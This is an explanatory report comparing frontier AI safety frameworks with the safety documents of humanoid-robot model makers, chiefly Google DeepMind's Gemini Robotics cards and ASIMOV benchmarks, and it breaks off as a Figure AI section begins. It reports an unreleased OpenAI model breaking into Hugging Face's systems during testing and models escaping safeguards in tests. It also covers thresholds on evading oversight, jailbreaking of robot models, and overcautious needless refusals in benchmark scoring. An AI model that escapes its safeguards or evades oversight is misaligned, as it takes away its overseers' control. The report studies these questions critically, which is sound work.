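# Safety frameworks at humanoid robot companies, compared with frontier AI safety frameworks

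## What frontier AI safety frameworks contain

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and two legs, though some have wheels. For decades engineers programmed the movements of these machines in detail. Newer humanoids run on large AI models that generate movements from camera images and plain-language instructions. Their makers are selling them to factories and warehouses and have begun to offer them for homes. A robot that can pick up anything in a kitchen can also do harm with it, and no maker can list every such case beforehand.

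Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, faced a similar difficulty a few years earlier. They could not predict exactly what a model would be able to do before training it, and some possible abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, were dangerous enough to need a plan in advance. They settled on the frontier AI safety framework, a published policy that links tests for severe risks to required safeguards and to decisions on development and release. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, stated in advance, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the policy requires the developer to add those safeguards.

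### From the first policies to the current versions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google published its framework on 17 May 2024.

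Four days later, the practice became an international pledge when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. According to the UK government, the companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

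The companies best known for building humanoids (Figure AI, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, 1X, Tesla and Unitree) did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The original 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The signatories involved in robotics mostly supply models. Google develops the Gemini Robotics models, and NVIDIA, which joined after the summit, publishes models for humanoids under the name GR00T. Elon Musk runs both xAI, which signed, and Tesla, which builds the Optimus humanoid and did not sign. The pledge covers frontier models in general, so even Google and NVIDIA took on no duty specific to robots by signing it.

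According to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies have rewritten them several times. Google's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026 and Anthropic's version 3.4 from 8 July 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. News searches covering October 2026 onward found no finished replacement.

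### Google DeepMind's framework, step by step

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, for example, sets out the whole sequence from risk to release. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe.

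The levels fall into four risk domains. Three cover misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth covers risks from the models themselves, which could speed up AI research beyond society's ability to manage it or could be misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions.

| Domain | Level | What the model can do at that level | Recommended security |
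|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | No level given |
| CBRN weapons | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe expected harm | 2+ |
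| AI research and misalignment | Tracked | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | No level given |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical (automation) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

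The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks protections for a model's weights by the strength of the attacker they should withstand. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Google added Level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

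Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around particular threat scenarios. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time so that the results come closer to what a determined user could get out of it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level (CCL), because a model that is already close might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google follows a response plan. It usually adds safeguards, but it may instead move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant.

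Later versions of a model get a lighter check after each round of post-training, in which developers refine a trained model's behaviour. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a handful of trusted testers.

The safeguards are security mitigations, which protect the model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit what users or the model itself can do with a dangerous ability. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users, closing accounts, and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Google then estimates the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, it must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe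 enough for a stated use.

Google uses this estimate to decide whether to release a model. It may release a model that is below every level. If a model has reached a misuse level, Google may release it to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Until then, Google can keep developing the model and using it internally if it considers the weights secure enough. In the domain of AI research and misalignment, Google also needs this approval for high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model automate AI research.

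Google's framework leaves a good deal of room for judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Google may count it in a model's favour that other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. It may also accept lower security if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The governance chapter is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews, and it names no responsible officer. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the authorities, but the framework does not require it to.

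None of the four domains covers physical injury by a machine that a model controls. The framework applies only to frontier models, which Google defines as highly general models with abilities near or above those of its other models. A compact model that only moves a robot's arms would probably fall outside that definition. Google leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices, and DeepMind publishes separate safety work on its robot models.

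### Where Anthropic and OpenAI differ

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans separately from its ambitious recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

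Anthropic's promise to pause is now conditional. For models able to automate AI research, it commits to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Outside those situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one.

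Anthropic goes further than Google on disclosure and outside scrutiny. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models, including its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer share the final decision. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. It must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic regularly briefs the trust, which is separate from the board, on its models and their risks. Robotics appears once in the policy, in a list of fields where automated research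 could upset the balance of power, but Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes decisions, and a board committee oversees both. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that relates these practices to new legal requirements.

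OpenAI's framework has also had the most public test. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and paused work on it. On 1 September, it confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026): given suitable tools, Astra could discover unknown software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing it from one stage to the next. The designation required stronger safeguards both during development and before release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but every step from finding to release took place inside the company.

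### Who sets and judges the thresholds

Critics mainly object that each developer writes its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. One example is OpenAI, which once said it would not release any model above "medium risk" but changed that policy in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer risk categories. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but noted that its safeguards sections generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without that requirement, a weak safeguard could satisfy the text.

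In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. It may well be right that rushed tests are worse, but it assessed its own lapses and extended the deadline it had missed.

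A developer acting in good faith can also misjudge which of its models are close to a threshold, in which case the threshold protects nobody. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. Other leading laboratories were also under scrutiny because their models had escaped safeguards during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

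These objections show that a framework is a weak constraint unless a law or an outside body backs it, but it still has value. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had published their earlier policies, outsiders could see that OpenAI dropped its "medium risk" rule and that Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. A company with no published policy can change its practice without outsiders noticing.

### Eight questions to put to a company

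The three frameworks differ in wording and strictness but share several components, each of which can be posed as a question to a company that builds humanoids or the models that run them. Only published material counts as an answer, because outsiders cannot check a private policy.

1. Does the company name severe risks? Google names four domains. A general statement that safety comes first names none.
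2. Does it set thresholds in advance? The company has to describe the level of ability or danger before a product reaches it, in terms specific enough that someone could dispute whether the product has.
3. Does it describe its tests and their timing? Google ties its full assessment to the first external release and its lighter checks to each round of post-training.
4. Does it tie safeguards to results? A list of safety features falls short of this. The company must say which result makes which safeguard compulsory.
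5. Does it say when it would stop or withhold a product? Anthropic's conditional promise to delay is a partial answer.
6. Does it protect its models and systems from theft or takeover? For a chatbot the main concern is stolen weights. For a robot it includes a stranger taking control of the body.
7. Does it assign responsibility and allow outside review? The strongest answer names a person who decides and an independent party who can examine the decision and publish criticism.
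8. Does it publish results and revisions? Test results allow readers to judge the product, and a log of changes allows them to see whether the standard has slipped.

Several of these questions need to be adapted for robots. A chatbot's safeguards act on the text going in or coming out, while a humanoid has several layers of control between the instruction and the movement, and a safeguard can act on any of them.

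### How a humanoid is controlled, and where safeguards sit

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to clear a kitchen table that has a pan of hot oil on it. In a typical modern design, the instruction first goes to an embodied reasoning model, an AI model that interprets the scene, plans the task and directs a second model that moves the robot. The reasoning model identifies the plates, glasses and pan, chooses the order of steps, and then sends the second model a short instruction such as "pick up the plate on the left".

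A vision-language-action model (VLA) uses that instruction and the camera images to determine the robot's movements, such as where the hand should go and how the fingers should close. Some companies merge the reasoning model and the VLA into one system. During teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and does much of what the VLA would otherwise do.

The VLA's output then goes to a whole-body controller, which is often conventional control software and sometimes a small trained network. Lifting a plate at arm's length shifts the robot's centre of mass, so this controller adjusts the legs, hips and trunk to keep the robot upright. It sends a target to each joint, where a motor controller regulates the current until the joint reaches the target. Lower layers have to work faster and have less to do with meaning.

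| Layer | Typical pace | Safeguards that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning model | About once a second, sometimes slower | Refusing dangerous instructions, recognising hazards, asking a person |
| VLA or remote operator | Tens to hundreds of commands a second | Training on careful handling, checks on proposed movements, secure remote access |
| Whole-body controller | Hundreds to about a thousand adjustments a second | Limits on speed, force and reach, keeping distance from people, controlled falls |
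| Motor controllers | Thousands of adjustments a second or more | Limits on current, torque and temperature |
| Separate safety circuits | Continuous | Emergency stop, monitoring of sensors and computers, safe shutdown |

Each layer catches some dangers and misses others. Only the upper layers could recognise that a robot should not carry hot oil over a crawling child, because the motor controllers detect only the pan's weight. Recognising that an action is dangerous because of what the objects and situation mean is called semantic safety. If a joint sensor fails and the arm swings, however, even the best reasoning model is too slow to help. Protection then depends on functional safety, the engineering that keeps the risk from failures in a machine's safety functions below a stated level.

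An emergency stop is harder to build into a humanoid than into most industrial machines. A factory arm bolted to the floor can cut power to its motors and hold its position with brakes. Most legged humanoids are dynamically stable, meaning they stay upright only while their motors balance them, so cutting the power may drop the robot onto anyone next to it. A safer stop might have the robot crouch or sit down before cutting power. The balance controller would then have to keep working during the emergency, making it a safety function that engineers must prove reliable.

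A network connection adds a danger at every layer. An attacker who gets in through the remote-control link or a software update may be able to bypass the reasoning model's refusals and send movement commands directly. Limits on speed and force still help, provided they run on hardware the attacker cannot reprogram.

Frontier frameworks were written for models that produce text, code and other digital output, so their tests and safeguards mainly cover the top rows of this table and the security of the model weights. Makers of industrial machinery have traditionally focused on the bottom rows, using force limits, safety circuits and emergency stops. A humanoid that runs on a large AI model needs both kinds of safeguards, and often one company trains the model while another builds the body.

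## Google DeepMind: safety documents for Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind has a frontier AI safety framework and supplies AI models that control humanoid robots, so it is the company most likely to have extended such a framework to robots. It publishes a good deal about robot safety, including tests that other laboratories can run on their own models. But its model cards, release posts and product pages do not connect test results to release decisions, which is the main purpose of a frontier framework.

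### The models and the robots they control

Google DeepMind introduced its first Gemini Robotics vision-language-action model (VLA) in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the model, which DeepMind built on Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model at the time. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) released version 1.5, with a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On a humanoid, these early models moved only the upper body, for tabletop tasks.

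Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, controls a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration on Apollo 2, a humanoid built by the Texan company Apptronik. Someone asks the robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. The release consisted of three models, and DeepMind gives different people access to each.

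| Model | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | VLA that moves full humanoids and two-armed robots | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Embodied reasoning model that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a VLA | Any developer, over the internet |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, without a network connection | Trusted testers |

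The robots still fail often. In DeepMind's tests, an Apollo 2 humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. A missed grasp is usually harmless, but it is more serious when the object is a glass or a pan of hot oil. A humanoid can also lose its balance while bending down.

On 10 November 2026 DeepMind released a new version of the VLA. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that DeepMind designed it to learn faster. Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the model "dynamically balances" the robot's centre of gravity so that it can step, squat and bend in cluttered rooms. An AI model therefore now helps keep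 a heavy machine upright, a task engineers used to leave entirely to conventional control software.

### Semantic, physical and operational safety

DeepMind has a "safety framework" for robots that is separate from its Frontier Safety Framework. The web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written around the 1.5 models, describes its three layers: semantic, physical and operational safety. Physical safety covers the robot's movement, including collisions, force and balance. Operational safety, in the ordinary sense of the term, covers the conditions of use, such as where the robot works and who supervises it. DeepMind compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through all of them.

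The page illustrates the semantic layer with a video of a child near an electrical outlet. Gemini Robotics 1.5 identifies the risk as electric shock and marks 3.5 seconds into the clip as the last moment when someone could still intervene. DeepMind also writes that the models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens. It warns that this feature is ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

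That warning has a fairly exact meaning, because the maker of a safety-rated function has shown, by analysis and testing against a standard, that it will fail dangerously no more often than a stated rate. Factories have relied on such functions for decades, for instance in light curtains that stop a press when a hand breaks the beam. A neural network that usually notices people may be very useful, but it cannot replace the light curtain without that evidence.

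The Swiss cheese comparison also depends on the layers having holes in different places. In DeepMind's design, the reasoning model both judges whether a situation is dangerous and calls for the stop when a person comes close. If glare blinds the camera or the model responds slowly, both fail together. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, proposes a separate monitor that watches the person, the robot and the room at a high rate. The monitor can slow or stop the robot under rules fixed beforehand, without waiting for the reasoning model. DeepMind would probably not object, since it recommends functional safety mechanisms underneath its own models, though somebody else has to build them.

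DeepMind calls both documents frameworks, but the one for robots describes how to arrange safeguards in layers and contains no capability thresholds. Under it, a robot maker should not rely on one layer, but there is no standard for how good any layer has to be, or account of what DeepMind would do if one proved too weak.

### From a robot constitution to the ASIMOV benchmarks

DeepMind's work on semantic safety began with written rules. In January 2024 it described AutoRT, a system in which AI models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots in office buildings and screened the proposals against a "Robot Constitution". The constitution was a list of instructions partly modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Its first rule was that a robot may not injure a human being, and later rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. DeepMind also used physical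 safeguards. The robots stopped when the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with a physical off switch kept every active robot in sight.

Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to measure how well a model applies written rules. They used AI models to turn hospital injury reports and images of real scenes into undesirable situations, then tested whether a model's verdict on an action matched people's. They also had AI models write constitutions from the same kind of data and then amend the rules to allow for exceptions. With the best of these constitutions, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with the handwritten constitutions or with none.

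The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, came out with Gemini Robotics 1.5. According to The Robot Report, it covered rare cases better, corrected the labelling and added new types of question and video. The benchmark has three kinds of test:

- Injury scenarios in text, drawn from accident reports. The model has to identify the type of risk and its severity, say whether a proposed action would make things safer, and estimate the severity afterwards.
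- Generated videos in which a safe situation turns unsafe. The model has to say when someone should intervene.
- Limits that belong to a particular robot, which the tester writes into the model's instructions. A robot that may lift no more than five kilograms, for example, should leave a ten-kilogram box alone.

*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* also describes models trained to reason explicitly about limits of the third kind. These models scored best on the tests of obeying constraints, and their written reasoning shows which limit they took into account. This helps in investigating an accident, provided that the written reasoning reflects what drove the decision.

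All of these tests evaluate a model's answers rather than a robot's actions. DeepMind has tried to partly address this with simulation. Its researchers used Veo, a video-generating model, to predict what a robot would do in scenes edited to include new objects. This let them look for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks. The robot in those trials had two arms and did not walk, so the trials don't show whether the method can predict a fall.

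### ASIMOV-Agentic and stopping near people

DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest of the benchmarks, with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests the reasoning model as a supervisor of the VLA. In DeepMind's design, the reasoning model calls the VLA as a "tool" by sending it a short instruction, much as a chatbot might call a calculator. The call itself is often the dangerous step, because the VLA will then try to carry out the instruction.

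*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists four abilities that the benchmark covers: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. In the earlier example of a humanoid clearing a kitchen table, the reasoning model should refuse to have the VLA carry the pan of oil over a crawling child. It should determine beforehand that a full stockpot is too heavy for the arm, or that a plate is out of reach. If it cannot tell whether a glass contains water or cleaning fluid, it should ask before pouring it away.

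This is a better test for a humanoid than the earlier ones because it concerns choices the robot has to make during a job, but it still leaves much untested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides robot safety into eight abilities, from recognising a risk to handing over control, and suggests ASIMOV-Agentic as a test for two of them. The first is making prudent decisions within the robot's limits. The second is coordination between the reasoning model and the layers below it, for which the benchmark tests decisions to stop or continue and whether calls to the VLA are feasible. According to the roadmap, the field has no executable tests for cancelling a command or for a person taking over.

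*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that after asking to cancel a movement, the software has to confirm that the movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding position before it sends a conflicting command. This may take only a moment for a robot arm on a bench, but a humanoid with one foot in the air and a tray in its hands has to finish the step or lower itself to reach such a position.

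Scoring is also difficult, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record of refusing dangerous calls. The Grid Robotics roadmap therefore recommends that developers report refusals, safely completed tasks, serious violations and needless refusals separately. Requests for help need the same treatment, because the owner of a robot that asked about every cup would soon learn to say yes without looking, and the safeguard would then provide very little protection.

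DeepMind states its results mainly as rankings. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beats both its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other frontier models on two further benchmarks. Safety Instruction Following measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints, and Human Proximity measures whether it detects people nearby. They also write that ER 2 "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes only when the area is clear. They do not say in the text of the announcement how close the person was, how many times they tried it, or how often the robot failed to stop. DeepMind refers readers to a separate technical report, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Evaluations*, for the evaluations on ASIMOV-Agentic. It has also released the benchmark data under an open licence, so outsiders can test other models on it.

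Parada correctly calls stopping when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". But a standard for protective functions also requires evidence of how often the function fails, so performing the behaviour in a test is far from enough to meet it. Ranking first among AI models does not provide that evidence, because the best model may still miss too many people.

The reasoning model's speed is another reason for caution. In one test, Hansen and Xu had ER 2 find the exact video frame in which something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. This gives an idea of the precision available, though the test does not measure how fast a robot stops. In 0.96 seconds, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels nearly half a metre. That may be good enough for deciding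 when a light bulb is tight, but the robot needs a faster layer underneath to keep an arm away from a face.

A model's careful answers also don't guarantee that it will act carefully. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven general-purpose models, including a Gemini model, and its title suggests that refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to robot control. ASIMOV-Agentic is a step in the right direction because it tests refusal when the model is directing another system. Trials on a moving humanoid, with deliberate faults and interruptions, would be stronger evidence.

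### What the model cards exclude

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's training, intended uses, limits and safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for its reasoning model, prohibits using the robotics models for "safety-critical applications or work". This includes healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to property. Users must also exercise discretion before using the models in production, in commercial settings or in public. The same passage appears in the April card for the previous version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), so DeepMind did not write it specifically for walking humanoids.

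Read literally, the prohibition rules out much of what people want humanoids for, because a malfunction in a heavy robot working beside people can foreseeably injure somebody, whether in a warehouse or a kitchen. A ban only on making the model responsible for a protective function would be sensible engineering advice, but DeepMind wrote "applications or work" and named whole sectors, which suggests a broader ban. Yet on the current product page, Google DeepMind calls the models "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments". A developer could take that as support for using one in a chemical plant, which the prohibition bans.

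The ER 2 card also relies heavily on other documents. DeepMind refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model on which it built ER 2, for the known limitations and most of the rules on acceptable use. For the risk analysis, it refers them to the report on Gemini Robotics 1.5. DeepMind says this earlier work is still relevant, and it probably is, but it dates from before the company's models could make a humanoid walk. The safety results are in the release post, and the newest evaluations are in the technical report. Someone deciding whether to put ER 2 in charge of a robot has to assemble the safety argument from at least five documents.

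The card for the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), is more specific about what DeepMind did not test. DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots that handle objects, and it excludes the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control from the card. It also warns that the model has difficulty with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. For humanoid makers, good results at a workbench therefore do not show how the model will behave when it also has to control legs.

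Nearly all the numbers in this card measure performance. With more practice data, the model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on one made by Dexmate. DeepMind writes that it also tracked collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and that it had testers try to provoke failures, but it gives no figures for any of these. Readers can therefore compare the success rates of two generations of the model, but they can't tell whether the newer one has fewer collisions.

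DeepMind also correctly notes in the card that the model produces physical actions instead of text, which reduces the usual risk of harmful content. But the usual risk categories fit such a model badly, because a person can read a chatbot's output before deciding whether to act on it, while a VLA's output moves the robot directly.

### Whether the Frontier Safety Framework reaches the robots

As of early December 2026, DeepMind had not mentioned an assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework in the ER 1.6, ER 2 or On-Device 2 cards, its two July release posts or the product pages for version 2.5. Since ER 2 is a further-trained version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, any assessment Google made of Flash would cover the underlying language model, but not much more, because none of the framework's levels concerns physical injury. A model could stay below all of them and still direct a humanoid to put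 a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

The VLAs are even further from the scope of frontier safety frameworks, because they are probably too specialised to count as frontier models. On-Device 2 takes in text, images and the positions of a robot's joints, and outputs numerical commands that move the joints, so testing it for knowledge of biological weapons would make little sense.

Leaving robots out of Google's framework is defensible, because the framework is meant for severe, large-scale harm. A clumsy humanoid usually endangers only the person next to it, and product safety rules have long covered dangerous machines. But DeepMind's models are meant to run on many kinds of robot. If several robot makers adopted the same reasoning model, a flaw in it would reach all their machines at about the same time, possibly through a single update, and many smaller injuries could add up to large-scale harm.

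DeepMind could adopt the procedure without the list of risks. The lighter checks that Google runs on its frontier models after each round of post-training would suit robot models too. Version 2.5 came a little over three months after version 2, and the Grid Robotics roadmap recommends testing safety again on the acting robot after every model update. DeepMind already has the benchmarks for much of such a check, but it would still have to decide in advance which result was too poor for release and who could approve an exception.

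### Who answers for a robot that runs on Gemini

DeepMind does not build Apollo 2, so it cannot make the whole robot safe by itself. In the On-Device 2 card, it recommends combining a VLA with a reasoning model, low-level controllers and functional safety mechanisms made for the particular hardware. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* gives similar advice for the first version. For a humanoid, this advice leads to the following division of work.

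| Part of the system | Who would normally supply it | Its share of the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | DeepMind | Recognising hazards, refusing, asking for help, calling for a stop |
| VLA | DeepMind | Carrying out the instruction with suitable movements |
| Low-level controllers | Robot maker | Avoiding collisions, keeping balance, limiting force |
| Functional safety mechanisms | Robot maker | Stopping safely when a component fails |
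| Workplace or home | Owner or operator | Choosing the task, keeping people clear, supervising |

The boundaries are less clear in practice, because DeepMind recommends low-level controllers for balance but advertises a VLA that takes part in balancing. Suppose a person steps in front of an Apollo 2, the reasoning model calls for a stop, and the robot falls onto someone else while stopping. The reasoning model did what DeepMind designed it to do, but Apptronik might argue that the VLA sent its controller a movement from which no controller could have recovered. Investigators would need records from both companies, and it would help if they had already agreed on which movements the controller may overrule.

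DeepMind puts much of the remaining responsibility on the user. It tells people who want to test the models, on its robot safety page, that it has not tried them on every make of robot and that using the models and any equipment safely is "your responsibility". This is reasonable for a research laboratory, but a family with a humanoid at home could do little to meet that responsibility because they can't inspect the model or test the robot's stop function.

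DeepMind also only recommends these layers. It does not state in the cards that a developer must show a working emergency stop before connecting a robot to one of its models. It limits the VLAs to partners and testers, which reduces the number of people who can misuse them, but any developer can use its reasoning model, ER 2. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 can send instructions to any VLA, or to any other control software that the developer registers as a tool. They show it directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack, and DeepMind has published the code. So someone whom DeepMind would not accept as a VLA tester can still use ER 2 to command a robot through another company's VLA.

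A proper safety case for Apollo 2 would have to combine evidence from both companies. DeepMind could provide evidence about its models' judgement, and Apptronik about the robot's balance, force and stopping. Together they would need to show that the robot stays safe when the model is wrong, and also when the model is right but the body cannot carry out its command in time.

### DeepMind's answers to the eight questions

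As of early December 2026, DeepMind's robotics model cards, release posts and product pages are strongest in describing its tests and weakest in explaining what follows from the results.

1. Severe risks: partly. DeepMind mentions collisions, electric shock, people coming too close and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards. It does not say which of these it regards as severe, or how it would rank one serious injury against many small ones.
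2. Thresholds set in advance: no. Parada calls ER 2 DeepMind's "safest robotics model to date", a claim that could be true of a model that was still too dangerous. A threshold might be the highest acceptable rate of failing to stop for a person at a given distance and speed.
3. Tests and their timing: partly. The ASIMOV benchmarks are detailed and open to outsiders, and DeepMind has brought out new ones with each major generation since March 2025. It has not promised to run them at fixed points, such as before every update.
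4. Safeguards tied to results: no. DeepMind recommends the same layers whatever the model scores, and a poor result on refusing unsafe calls would not by itself oblige anybody to add a safeguard.
5. Conditions for stopping or withholding a product: no. DeepMind does withhold its VLAs from the public in practice, but it does not explain what would persuade it to release them more widely or to withdraw access.
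6. Protection from theft and takeover: partly. In the first On-Device card DeepMind names jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, as a risk for robots. The On-Device 2 card does not repeat the point. Because that model sits on the customer's robot and needs no network, DeepMind cannot count on spotting misuse in its traffic or cutting off an account.
7. Responsibility and outside review: partly. Google DeepMind says that it works with outside experts, policymakers and its own Responsibility and Safety Council. It names nobody who decides whether a robot model is safe enough, and it commits to no independent review of that decision. Anyone may run the public benchmark, but this lets outsiders examine a model and not the reasons for releasing it.
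8. Results and revisions: partly. DeepMind publishes comparisons between models and dates its cards, which it says it may update from time to time. The cards carry no log of changes. Publishing the collision rates that it already tracks would be a cheap improvement, and it would let robot makers see whether a new version is safer for the people around it.

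## Figure AI: the announced safety center and the lawsuit by its former safety head

Figure AI, a Californian company founded by Brett Adcock in 2022, builds both its humanoids and Helix, the vision-language-action model that controls them. It is therefore responsible for the safety of the robot's body, which DeepMind mostly leaves to its partner Apptronik. In January 2025 Figure promised regular public reports on the safety of its robots, including a list of failures, which is more than DeepMind has promised. About seven months later it dismissed the engineer who had announced the reports, and he sued.

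### The Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety

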